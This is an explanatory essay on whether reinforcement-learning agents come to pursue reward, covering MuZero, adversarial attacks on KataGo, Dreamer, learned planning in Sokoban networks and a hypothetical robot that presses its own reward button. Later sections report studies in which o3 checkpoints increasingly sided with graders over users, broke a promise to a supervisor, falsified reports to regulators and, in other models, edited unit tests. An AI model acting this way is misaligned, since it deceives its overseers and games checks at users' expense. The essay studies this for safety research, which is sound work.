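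The learned world model has the same weakness. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) studied 20 or 30 MuZero agents for each of three tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft and playing the Atari game Breakout. It compared the reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the reward the sequence actually earned. The less likely the agent was to take a sequence, the larger the error. In the first two tasks, models from early training also misjudged the better policies that the same agents learned later.

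Jinke He and colleagues then had the model plan without guidance, giving every action the same prior and replacing the value function with random simulated play. This search had some success at balancing the pole but failed completely at the spacecraft task and Breakout. With the policy's priors restored, the search did better than the policy alone on the pole and spacecraft tasks but not on Breakout. The priors made the search faster and kept it to actions whose results the model could predict well.

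With the value function in place, as in normal use, the agents did substantially better by searching than by following their policies. This seems to conflict with the small gains from search that Hamrick and colleagues measured. Jinke He and colleagues suggest that the policies of those earlier agents may already have been near their best, leaving little for search to improve.

A trash robot built like MuZero is less likely than a pure planner to press the button. Pressing it is an unfamiliar action, so the robot's policy would give it a low prior and its search would seldom consider it. The robot therefore keeps some of the protection that a trained policy gets from never having tried the button. This protection is unreliable, because the model could overestimate the button's value as easily as underestimate it, and a long enough search would eventually consider pressing it.

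Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained a decoder that turns MuZero's hidden states back into pictures, so that people can see the states it predicts while planning. Adding the decoder had little effect on how well MuZero played. In the board games Go and Gomoku, the pictures stayed accurate for a few steps and had blurred by the twentieth. In three Atari games they were less accurate, and small moving objects such as the ball in Breakout could blur or disappear. MuZero still played well because its planning corrected many of these errors, although very large search trees could make it play worse. Such a decoder could help an evaluator check whether a robot's favoured plan ends with trash in the can or with a hand on the button.

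### Attacks on KataGo

Gwern's argument depends on search correcting the network's errors, and experiments on KataGo show how slowly that can happen. KataGo is a freely available Go program that learns and plays much as AlphaZero does and is far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to exploit KataGo's mistakes. Training these opponents, which lose to human amateurs, took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

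One of these opponents leads KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. It won all 1,000 games against the bare network. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo ran 4,096 simulations per move, 82% with a million and 72% with ten million. The last two figures come from only 50 games each, but the trend is in the direction Gwern predicts. Ten million simulations take over an hour per move on good home hardware, and Go has roughly 10¹⁷² possible states, so a search that removed all such errors is far from feasible.

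KataGo usually rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of these games, and often changed its estimate only one move before losing the ring. As in the earlier example, the network overrates A, but the loss is delayed longer and lies beyond what the search examines.

A simpler attack shows search working as Gwern describes. The opponent tricked KataGo's bare network into passing too early, then passed as well, which ended the game with KataGo behind on points. This opponent won 99.9% of games against the bare network, but only 15% when KataGo ran just eight simulations per move. The true result is only two turns away, so even a small search has a chance of finding it. However, a version of the attack that used more compute to simulate KataGo's own search still won 88%.

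KataGo's developer responded to the ring attack by adding examples of it to KataGo's training. The original opponent soon lost almost every game, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it won 47% against the improved KataGo at 4,096 simulations. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) describes two more rounds. A new version of the attack won 65% of games against KataGo's December 2023 network at 4,096 simulations. After the developer trained on examples of that attack, another version won 56% against the May 2024 network at 65,536 simulations.

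Gwern doubts that these attacks count against planners, because agents without search tend to be even easier to exploit. The results for the bare network support this. The losses also don't show that KataGo aims at something other than winning. A person who overlooks a trap in chess still wants to win, and KataGo drops its high estimate as soon as the search reaches the capture. If it valued rings of stones for their own sake, finding the capture would not change its estimate so completely.

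For predicting what the program will do, though, a mistaken estimate has much the same effect as a misplaced goal until the search looks far enough ahead to correct the estimate. No one could have predicted that KataGo would build the ring just from knowing that the rules reward only winning, because that depended on what its network had learned to overrate.

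## Judging actors trained in imagined experience: Dyna and Dreamer

MuZero runs its world model every time it acts. Agents that use a world model only in training fall outside Turner's exception. But his argument doesn't fit them perfectly either, because they can be rewarded for actions they took only inside the world model.

### Dyna

Richard Sutton's Dyna, from 1991, set the pattern for training on imagined experience. A Dyna agent acts, records what happened and fits a model to the record. Between real steps it picks a state and an action, uses the model to predict the reward and next state, and learns from the prediction as though it had really happened. Some versions train a policy this way, while others update a Q-learning table.

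This kind of practice makes the trash robot prefer its button much sooner. The plain Q-learner needed 24 presses, or about 4,800 decisions, before it preferred the button to the trash. A Dyna robot still has to press the button once by accident, which takes about 200 decisions on average, but it stores that press in its model and can then rehearse it. If it makes ten imagined updates after each real decision, and half of them concern the button, it rehearses the other 23 presses in about five decisions, so its preference changes after about 205.

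In its simplest form, Dyna rehearses only actions that the agent has already tried in that state, because its table has no entry for the others. Rehearsal can therefore reinforce a button press many times over, but only after the agent has actually made one. A neural network world model returns a prediction for any action, so an agent that uses one can practise actions it has never taken.

### PlaNet searches and Dreamer does not

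Turner's argument applies to only one of two agents that have almost the same world model. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) describes the exempt agent, PlaNet. It learns an encoder that compresses camera images into a hidden state, a transition model that predicts the next hidden state, and a reward model. It has no policy network or value function. Each time a new image arrives, it uses the cross-entropy method to search from scratch for an action sequence with high predicted reward.

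PlaNet scores thousands of action sequences per step and chooses among them by predicted reward alone, so the exception covers it. It can also fail as explicit planners do, by exploiting mistakes in its world model. Hafner and colleagues point out that a model without any randomness makes this easy, and they built random transitions into theirs.

Dreamer followed a year later. Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2019), in *Dream to Control*, kept PlaNet's kind of world model and replaced the search with a trained actor. The program repeats three steps:

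1. It fits the world model and the reward model to all the experience recorded so far.
2. It takes hidden states that the agent really reached and lets the actor continue from them inside the world model for a fixed number of steps. The reward model and a critic label each imagined state with a predicted reward and value. The program then adjusts the actor to raise these numbers, and the critic to predict them better.
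3. It lets the actor loose in the real environment, with a little random noise added to its actions, and records what happens.

In the third step, the program computes the current hidden state from the agent's observations and samples one action from the actor. It doesn't predict the reward of that action or of any alternative.

Dreamer outperformed PlaNet even though only PlaNet searches when choosing actions. On 20 simulated control tasks, Dreamer averaged 823 points after five million steps, and PlaNet averaged 332. The best model-free agent averaged 786 after a hundred million steps. The comparison with PlaNet doesn't isolate the effect of search, because Dreamer also had a critic that estimated rewards beyond the end of its imagined runs and PlaNet did not.

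### DreamerV3 and Dreamer 4

Later versions kept this division of labour. According to PyTorch's *DreamerV3 in a nutshell*, the real environment in DreamerV3 supplies data for the world model, while the policy improves mostly through imagined experience.

Dreamer 4 learns without practicing in the real game. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play. The program first learns to predict the video, then learns to imitate the players' actions and predict their rewards, and finally improves the imitating policy on imagined runs. In the real game, it made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes and found diamonds in 0.7%. Another agent, adapted from a large vision-language model to imitate the same players, made the pickaxe in 11%. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), in a later update,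 compares this training process to that of language models, which also train first on recorded data and then on runs they generate themselves.

| Agent | What imagined practice trains | What picks the action | Search while acting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dyna | Policy or Q-table | The policy, or the highest stored value | No |
| PlaNet | Nothing | Comparison of predicted rewards | Yes |
| Dreamer, DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 | Actor and critic | The actor | No |

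The first premise of Turner's argument therefore holds for the Dreamer agents, since the actor doesn't use predicted reward to choose actions. A Dyna agent with a Q-table should be judged the same way as any other Q-learner.

An evaluator can check the verdict on Dreamer by deleting parts of the program. Without its reward model and critic, the agent acts exactly as before. The world model can't be deleted entirely, because the actor takes its hidden state as input. That state carries information about reward because it was trained partly to predict reward. In Dreamer 4, the policy and the reward model are small networks that read the output of the same large network. Neither receives the other's output, and the reward model predicts the next few rewards without comparing actions. Anyone arguing that Dreamer 4 is really a planner would have to find that comparison inside the learned network,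 since the written program contains none.

### Credit for presses that never happened

Turner's premise about exploration, that training gives credit only to behaviour that occurred, is weaker here because a Dreamer agent gets most of its credit in imagined episodes. Suppose the trash robot presses its button with probability 0.001, as before, and each episode is one decision.

| Practice | Episodes | Presses on average | Chance of at least one press |
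|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 100 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| Imagined | 100,000 | 100 | Almost 100% |

If the reward model predicts 10 for a press, this is far more practice than the robot needs. With the update rule and step size used earlier, about four presses were enough to make it press more than half the time. The robot will probably reach that rate within a few thousand imagined decisions, quite possibly before it has touched the real button.

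If the reward model predicts 0 for a press, the same imagined practice makes pressing rarer on average, because each imagined press gets less reward than binning trash would have. Binning trash gives a reward of 1, so imagined practice makes pressing more common if the predicted reward for a press is above 1 and rarer if it is below 1, whatever reward the real button would give.

So the reward model has to predict a high reward for something the robot has never done, as the signal model did when a person had pressed the button but the robot had not.

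The world model's hidden state also has to register whether the button is up or down, or no imagined run can lead to the reward. There is some evidence that large world models can do this for unfamiliar actions. Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4's world model on video from all three regions of Minecraft but gave it the players' key presses for only one. On two measures of image accuracy, its predictions for actions in the other two regions closed 76% and 80% of the gap between a model given no key presses and one given all of them. A robot that had watched people press buttons might similarly predict what its own finger would do, but its predictions could also be wrong. People who played inside the Dreamer 4 model completed 14 of 16 tasks, but inventory items sometimes changed into other things.

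Distance also limits what the robot can learn from imagination, because imagined runs start from states it really reached and last a limited number of steps. If the runs are 15 steps long and the cupboard is 40 steps from anywhere the robot has been, it will never press the button in imagination. Training could then lead it toward the cupboard only if the critic happened to overrate the corridor that leads there.

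Training in imagination can do little to reinforce an action that the actor almost never chooses. The same actor chooses the real and the imagined actions, so Turner's robot, which foresees what pressing the button would do to it, avoids the imagined button too. But it has to avoid the button more reliably, because it makes many more decisions in imagination. A robot that slips once in 10,000 decisions will probably make 100 real decisions without pressing the button, but it will press it about ten times in 100,000 imagined ones.

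A robot that keeps acting in the real world during training gets some correction. If its reward model wrongly predicts 10 for pressing the button, the actor learns to press it, the real press earns nothing, and the reward model is updated on that result. This corrects false predictions of reward from the button but leaves accurate ones in place. Dreamer 4 doesn't get this correction, because its training ends before its first real action.

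### How Dreamer 4 limits wishful practice

An agent trained only in imagination will exploit a world model that overestimates its chances of success. When training the policy, Hafner and colleagues drew half of each batch from clips in which the player succeeded at a task, but they kept those clips out of the world model's training to avoid what they call "optimistic generations". If one attempt in ten to open a locked cupboard succeeds, then mixing equal numbers of ordinary and successful attempts would raise the success rate in the training data to 55%. A world model trained on that data would let the robot open cupboards far more easily in imagination than in reality.

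Dreamer 4 also updates its policy differently from REINFORCE. For each imagined action, it uses only whether the result was better or worse than the critic predicted, not by how much. It averages over the better and worse actions separately and weights the two averages equally. A further term penalises the policy for moving away from a frozen copy of itself that was trained only to imitate the recordings.

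When this rule is applied to the trash robot, an accurate critic's estimate is 1.009, so binning trash, which earns 1, counts as slightly worse than expected. Button presses are then the only actions in the better group, and they get half the weight of the update however rare they are, as long as the batch contains one. The push on the button's score is 0.5, compared with an average of 0.009 for REINFORCE, so the habit spreads quickly. But if the critic's estimate is about 2% too low, at 0.99, binning also counts as better than expected. Presses then make up only a thousandth of the better group, the average push is zero, and the habit doesn't spread.

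The penalty limits how often the robot presses the button. With the weight of 0.3 that Dreamer 4 uses, and a frozen copy that presses once in a thousand decisions, the update's push towards pressing and the penalty balance when the robot presses about 45% of the time. Raising the button's predicted reward from 10 to a million wouldn't change that, because the update ignores the size of the reward. An ordinary policy gradient with the same penalty would settle at about ten billion presses for each piece of trash binned, even with the reward at 10. Staying close to human behaviour therefore protects the robot better when the update ignores reward size, but a robot that presses its own button in 45% of its decisions still isn't safe.

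### When the gradient passes through predicted reward

The way the first Dreamer learns from its imagined runs fits Turner's account even less well. REINFORCE uses reward only as a multiplier. Dreamer's reward model, critic and transition model, however, are all neural networks, so the program can calculate how a small change in an action would change the later states and, through them, the predicted reward. It then adjusts the actor to raise that prediction.

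Suppose the robot aims its hand at position 0 on a shelf, and noise moves the hand 0.1 metres left or right. The button is to the right. The reward model predicts a reward of 1 + 2x for a hand at position x, so the predicted reward rises by 2 per metre toward the button. REINFORCE multiplies the reward by the hand's displacement from where the robot aimed and divides by the variance of the noise, 0.01.

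| Where the hand lands | Predicted reward | Push on the aim, from sampled reward | Push on the aim, from the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (toward the button) | 1.2 | 12 | 2 |
| −0.1 (away from it) | 0.8 | −8 | 2 |
| Average | 1.0 | 2 | 2 |

The two methods give the same gradient on average, so passing the gradient through the reward model doesn't change the actor's objective. But their updates from a single run can differ. When the hand lands on the left, REINFORCE makes that mistake more likely, because the reward was still positive, and later runs have to outweigh it. Following the reward model's slope pushes the robot toward the button even on that run.

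Turner describes reward as strengthening what the agent did, or at least as making that kind of action more likely. Dreamer's update can favour an action that the robot hasn't taken even in imagination, because the reward model indicates where more reward lies. A planner uses its reward model in a similar way, but it does so before every action, whereas Dreamer does so only during training and stores the result in the actor.

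The slope doesn't help the actor when reward comes all at once. If the prediction stays at 1 until the hand touches the button and then jumps to 10, the slope is zero everywhere short of the button. Neural networks tend to smooth such jumps into ramps, which can guide the actor toward the button or toward something else that the model doesn't distinguish from it. Discrete choices, such as which key to press, have no slope and need an approximation. Dreamer 4 went back to learning from sampled actions.

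### Leaps of exploration and a bet about cheese

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner conceded that nobody can rule out agents that strongly value reward, but he denied that they are the default outcome. Oliver Sourbut replied in the comments that model-based agents with creative exploration would make leaps more readily, possibly including to wireheading. He noted that even people who aren't especially creative keep finding new ways to wirehead, despite societies' great effort to steer them away from it.

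Dreamer fits this worry only in part. Its actor takes the same kinds of actions in imagination as it does in its environment, only far more often. Sourbut's expectation applies better to an agent that searches its world model for plans unlike any it has tried, or one that earns extra reward for novelty.

A disagreement between Turner and the pseudonymous writer Max H came closer to a test. It began in the comments on an analysis by Peli Grietzer and Turner of a model-free agent that moves a mouse through mazes. In training, the cheese was always in a five-by-five area in the top right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent reached it in 69.1% of the mazes where it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The agent was more likely to go for cheese near the mouse or the corner.

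Max H predicted that DreamerV3, given the same training, would find the cheese more often, perhaps always, and expected later versions to look even more like pure maximizers of the reward function. Turner expected DreamerV3 to learn faster but still sometimes fail to find the cheese. A success rate above 90% would somewhat surprise him, and one above 99% would surprise him a lot. Max H offered even odds on 90%. Turner said he didn't know the algorithm, and that the case would be substantially different if DreamerV3 planned with its world model while acting. Max H replied that DreamerV3 does no tree search when it acts.

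Neither result would reveal whether the agent wants reward, because the cheese is the only source of reward in the maze. The bet was whether better training teaches the agent to pursue the cheese instead of the corner. Imagined practice alone seems unlikely to do that. Dreamer's imagined runs begin in the training mazes, where the cheese is always near the corner, and its reward model learns from the same mazes. If the reward model has learned to predict reward for reaching the corner, another 100,000 imagined runs will teach the actor to go to the corner.

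Max H also suggested scattering the cheese over 25 random squares in the training mazes, and Turner agreed that this had a good chance of producing something closer to a general cheese-seeker. Enlarging the area where cheese could appear had not been enough, since agents trained with cheese anywhere in a 15-by-15 area still sometimes headed for the corner.

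## Judging policies that may have learned to plan

Policy-gradient training makes some actions more likely, but it doesn't determine how the network chooses them. If planning earns more reward than habit, training may produce a planner. Gwern therefore argues that Turner's scope note doesn't save his argument, because a network trained with PPO or REINFORCE can contain a planner that nobody programmed, and that planner may optimize reward.

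### Gwern's two-armed bandit

Gwern borrows the example of a two-armed gambling machine from the neuroscientist Matthew Botvinick. The left arm pays 1 and the right arm pays 0. REINFORCE trains a feed-forward network, which has no memory and here no input, until it nearly always picks left. The experimenter then stops the training and swaps the payouts. The network keeps picking left and earns almost nothing. Gwern agrees with Turner that reward is not the optimization target of this network, because it has only learned an action that used to pay.

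Resuming training helps only slowly. REINFORCE multiplies each update by the reward, so picking the left arm, which now gives a reward of 0, changes nothing. The network learns only when it picks the right arm. If it does so once in a thousand tries at first, and the step size is 0.1, it needs about 5,500 tries on average before it picks both arms equally often.

Gwern then replaces the network with a recurrent one, which carries information from one try to the next, and gives it its past rewards as input. The training algorithm stays the same. After a swap, this network picks the wrong arm a few times, perhaps five, and then abruptly switches to the other, even though its weights are frozen.

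Gwern's explanation is that the network has learned the equivalent of a Bayesian calculation of whether the arms have swapped. Suppose the better arm pays 80% of the time and the worse arm 20%, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a swap has just happened. A failure is four times as likely after a swap, so each failure multiplies the odds of a swap by four. After four failures in a row, the chance of a swap is 20%. After five it is 51%, so the other arm is now more likely to pay.

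The network learns this only if the arms sometimes swap during training. If the left arm had always given the reward, a network that ignored its rewards would have scored just as well. Researchers call the method meta-reinforcement learning because slow training produces a network that itself learns quickly.

Gwern concludes that REINFORCE has in this case produced an algorithm for which reward is the optimization target. Gwern also points to evolution, which cannot plan but produced people who plan how to win at Go. Turner had used evolution to show that selecting for an outcome doesn't have to produce agents that care about it. The two points are compatible, because training can produce a planner that pursues reward but doesn't have to. We therefore can't tell whether a policy pursues reward just from knowing which algorithm trained it.

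### From planner back to habit

A system that plans can also be replaced by one that doesn't. Planning takes a lot of computation, so it is often worth training a faster policy to copy what a planner does, which is how AlphaZero's policy network learns from its search. Gwern suggests replacing the recurrent network with a single rule: if the rewards in the history add up to more than five, repeat the last action, and otherwise switch. This would avoid millions of calculations per decision.

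The rule also switches arms without any training, but it doesn't predict or compare anything. Fast switching is therefore evidence that reward affects the agent's choice while it acts, but not that the agent plans. The recurrent network may contain something closer to Gwern's rule than to a Bayesian calculation, since the rule and the calculation can behave almost identically on this machine.

### Networks that can see their reward

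Gwern's recurrent network can adapt because it receives its reward as an input. Many policies have no such input. The trash robot, for example, might receive only camera images, while its reward goes to the training program. If its weights are frozen and someone changes what earns reward without changing how the room looks, the robot can't respond to the change, however well it plans.

Suppose instead that the robot does receive its rewards, and that in training it was rewarded for trash on some days and for washing dishes on others, with no sign of which day it was. It would learn to try both jobs and continue with the one that was rewarded. If it later bumped into its button and received a reward of 10, the same routine might lead it to press again immediately, whereas the ordinary policy needed about four presses, with training after each, to form the habit. Turner's premise that training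 gives credit only to behaviour that occurred therefore gives much less assurance that this robot won't keep pressing the button, because one accidental press may be enough to start it.

The robot might treat reward only as evidence of which job it should do that day, but Everitt and Hutter's proof suggests that such an agent can act just like one that plans to maximize its reward signal. The robot still might not apply its routine to buttons, which never led to reward in training.

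Gwern adds that if the network received a message identifying which arm gives the reward, it would learn to switch arms without having to fail first. Language models are often in a similar position. They don't usually receive their reward as a number, but they can read instructions, test files and other text that indicates how a grader will score them.

### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The most detailed evidence of learned planning comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a recurrent network that plays Sokoban well after model-free training. The network receives the board as input but not its reward, and it has no built-in world model or search. It solves more puzzles when it has extra time before its first move,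 which suggests planning but could have another cause.

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Thomas Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence its actions. The agent's network has three layers, each of which holds 32 numbers for every square of the board. They trained probes (simple classifiers) to predict from these numbers whether the agent would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own path. Both kinds did far better than probes that saw only the board.

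Together, the predictions traced routes between boxes and targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

A probe can pick up information that a network stores but never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the network's activations. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the squares on the short route and, at the start of the long route, its pattern for the correct direction. An edit succeeded if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

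| Layer edited | Agent's route | Same edit, random pattern | Box's route | Same edit, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results are strong evidence that the network acts on its plans. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker and consists mainly of example levels in which it drops a blocked route and finds another.

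In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested a network of the same design on harder levels. Their probe predicted box pushes 50 steps ahead with over 90% accuracy. Editing the box plan changed the agent's action as intended in 49% of cases, or 83% if success with any one of the alternative directions counted. The agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level, although each step reduces its reward. Making it wait for six steps at the start removed about 75% of these circles, so the agent seems to walk in circles to gain time for planning.

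### What the Sokoban network scores its plans by

A Sokoban agent earns 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it puts on a target. It loses 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every step. If it chose between plans by predicted reward, it would take the shorter of two routes that both work.

The network has a critic that predicts reward, and Taufeeque and colleagues looked for similar predictions attached to competing plans. A probe that read the whole board recovered at least 97.7% of the variation in the critic's output, but probably by counting the squares the agent was going to step on. Probes that read one square at a time revealed no separate values for different plans. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't generate several plans and choose the one with the highest predicted value.

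*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) later traced the mechanism through the network's weights. Some of the network's numbers at each square represent a push in a particular direction. The weights extend a route one square at a time, and walls produce negative numbers that spread back along the route and erase it. When two routes compete, the one with the larger numbers suppresses the other. The paper compares these numbers to the estimates in Q-learning because they pass information about good and bad outcomes back along a route, and the network uses them to choose between actions. Unlike proper estimates of reward, they leave out the penalty for each step.

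The researchers started the network with two partly built routes for the same box, one 13 squares long and the other 7. When both routes were missing their last two squares, the network chose the longer one, which earns 0.6 less reward if each square takes one step. When the longer route was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network usually takes short routes in normal play because it finishes building them sooner.

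Taufeeque and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer, the term that *Risks from Learned Optimization* uses for a trained system that pursues an objective of its own. The network supports Gwern's claim that model-free training can produce a planner. It also supports Turner, because the planner's criterion is something that correlated with reward in training. Turner's exception therefore doesn't cover the network, even though it compares routes while acting. The difference between that criterion and reward is harmless in Sokoban, and the researchers had to construct an artificial conflict to expose it.

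The findings may not extend far beyond this design, whose grid of numbers matches the game's grid. The 2025 study found similar mechanisms in four more separately trained networks. Bush and colleagues also saw signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a small version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

### Language models have already read about reward

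In 2025, Turner qualified his reply about the robot in the blue room. He admitted that he had not understood what pretraining, in which a language model learns from a vast amount of text, would make possible. He now thinks that training on human ratings "may well reinforce such thoughts", and that the question will have to be settled with evidence.

A language model's training data includes text about graders, unit tests and people who cheat on them, so the model may already reason about its own grader occasionally. A policy gradient can then strengthen that reasoning.

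In March 2026, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya reported on OpenAI's alignment blog that the company's reasoning model o3 reasoned more about rewards, grading and oversight as its capabilities training went on. The increase appeared in alignment tests, capability tests and games. However, what a model writes about its grader may not affect its actions, and it may act on beliefs about the grader that it never writes down.

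### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether such beliefs affect what a model does. They took two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer double ones. For the other copy, they reversed the preferences. The measure is then:

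gap = (rate of single quotes when the grader wants them) − (rate of single quotes when the users want them)

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preferences over someone else's. The documents have to include this conflict because a helpful model told only what the grader rewards might treat that as what users want too. The documents describe what people and graders prefer but never how AI models behave, so the model has no example to imitate.

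The team applied the test to four checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, from o3's capabilities training. The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew as training went on, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gaps changed comparatively little when the documents set these other authorities against one another.

In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task. The documents described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, or a grader that rewards honesty and leaders who want the task finished.

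| Checkpoint | Broke promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke promise, grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A second honesty test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. The method also gave the expected result for models that had learned to edit unit tests after Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained them by rewarding them for passing those tests. For one choice of coding style, the average gap was 33 points for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to edit the tests. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 points to 15.

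### How far this supports Gwern

One alternative explanation is that later checkpoints absorb documents better. The small changes in the other pairings count against this, and Højmark and colleagues found that neither this nor several other alternatives could account for the result. A participant in the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation and oversight*, the March report, suggests that after capabilities training a model may just follow a general expectation to obey instructions and finish the task. That could explain why the late checkpoint usually breaks its promise, but not why it almost stops doing so when the documents describe a grader that rewards honesty.

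It is harder to determine whether the model plans for reward or has learned a habit of doing whatever graders are said to reward. The coding-style tests don't distinguish between these, because the documents name the rewarded style and the model only has to copy it. The honesty test requires more, since the model has to work out how keeping its promise would affect the grade. In one transcript that the researchers picked as an illustration, the late checkpoint reasons that if it kept its promise, the tests would fail and the grader would mark the attempt as a failure. It then decides to break the promise. If that reasoning determined the action, the model was comparing options by their predicted grade, in text that people can read.

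The behaviour also comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. In another selected example, a user asks for an odd number while attached data indicates that the grader rewards even ones, and the model gives an even number, pursuing reward instead of doing the task. But Turner's definition requires an agent to make such choices reliably, and in tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, the early and late o3 checkpoints aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42% of runs. Some of these choices may also have served a further goal, such as avoiding retraining.

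Evidence from inside models supports the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues summarise findings by Anthropic that its Claude Fable 5 model represents environments differently depending on how easy they are to cheat in, and that this difference grew during training. When researchers weakened the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. Like the edits to the Sokoban network, this result indicates that the model uses what it represents, but it doesn't show whether the model predicts a reward for each option.

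The o3 results come from one training run, mostly short tasks, and checkpoints that had not had safety training. In a related test, *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released o3 scored lower than two of these checkpoints, and a commenter suggested that this was due to safety training. But lower scores are hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues found transcripts in which a model recognised that it was being tested and sided with users because it expected the graders to reward that. This is partly why they changed the model's beliefs through training instead of stating the grader's preference in the prompt.

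### Telling a reward-planner from a habit

To show that a network has learned to plan for reward, researchers would need to find internal representations of its options, each option's predicted outcome, and a score that rises and falls with expected reward. They would then need to show that changing only the score changes the choice. The Sokoban studies found candidate routes and parts of a world model, but the score they found left out a penalty that the reward function includes. Nobody has yet traced a choice in this detail in the largest language models.

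A behavioural test can help if the model can't pass it by copying. The invented documents could describe only what the grader measures, such as how quickly a program runs, and leave the model to choose between two unfamiliar ways of writing the program. If the model switches to the slower version when the documents describe a grader that rewards slowness, it must have predicted how each version would affect its grade. A model with a habit of pleasing graders would have nothing to copy, and would probably write whatever had earned reward before.

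If a network passed both kinds of test, it would be in the same category as AIXI and tree search on explicit reward. Turner made this exception only for hardcoded planners, but it applies equally whether a programmer wrote the comparison of predicted rewards or policy gradient training produced it.

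## Testing the judgement: change the reward and watch the behaviour

Reading an agent's code may not show how it chooses, because learned parts can influence its choices more than a search written into the code, and a network without such a search may have learned one. An evaluator can instead run a revaluation test, which changes what earns reward in one place and checks whether the agent acts differently elsewhere before any new trial and error there.

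### Rats and spoiled food

Psychologists developed the test for animals. *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* (Akam, Costa and Dayan, 2015) describes the usual version. A rat learns to press two levers, each of which delivers a different flavour of pellet. Away from the levers, the experimenter pairs one flavour with illness. The rat then gets the levers back, but they no longer deliver food. A rat that predicts what each lever brings will avoid the one for the flavour paired with illness. A rat that presses out of habit will treat the levers alike, because pressing either one earned good food and never led to illness.

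The two levers matter because a rat that feels unwell might press less in general. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, half the rats became ill after eating pellets and the other half after drinking sugar solution, so a general preference for one food couldn't explain the result either.

The experimenter withholds food during the test so that the animal can't learn from new experience with it. In *Stimulus control of habits*, rats that had learned to dislike sucrose pellets pressed the lever as much as other rats did while no pellets came. They pressed less once pressing produced pellets again. An experimenter who ran only the rewarded test could have mistaken this new learning for planning.

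Akam and colleagues add that rats usually pass the test at first but can stop passing after long training, which psychologists interpret as a shift from planning to habit. A test result therefore applies only to the stage of training at which the agent was tested.

### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, replaced the single spoiled food with many small changes in value. Seventeen people each completed about 200 trials. On each trial, a person chose between options A and B. Option A led to screen 1 on 70% of trials and to screen 2 on the rest, while option B did the reverse. The person then chose again on that screen for a chance to win money, and the chances of winning drifted slowly.

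The most informative trials are those where an option leads to its unusual screen and the person wins there. Suppose every option and screen starts with a value of 0.5, and a person chooses option A, lands on its unusual screen (screen 2) and wins. With a step size of 0.2, a learner that simply credits its last choice raises A's value to 0.6. A planner instead raises screen 2's value to 0.6, then works out which option is more likely to lead there.

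| | Value of A | Value of B | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the win | 0.50 | 0.50 | Either |
| Habit learner, after the win | 0.60 | 0.50 | A |
| Planner, after the win | 0.53 | 0.57 | B |

People used both habit and planning. When Daw and colleagues fitted a model that mixed the two, the median weight was 61% on habit and 39% on planning, although individuals varied a lot.

A strategy without planning can produce the planner's pattern. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that learned fixed responses to the previous trial, such as choosing B after a win on screen 2. It never predicted where B would lead, but the standard analysis classed it as a planner. They also found that planning has little benefit in the original task. Their simulated planner won on 55.7% of trials and their simple habit learner on 55.8%.

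*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) used a model-free policy-gradient method to train a recurrent network on a version of the task, giving it its past rewards as input. The network's choices showed the planner's pattern, and they fell to chance when it no longer received its rewards. But each option kept the same usual screen throughout training, so the network could have learned responses like those of Akam's agent. The paper acknowledges that the pattern has other explanations. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) found the same pattern in a language model given the task as text and concluded that the model was planning, but the pattern could have other explanations there too.

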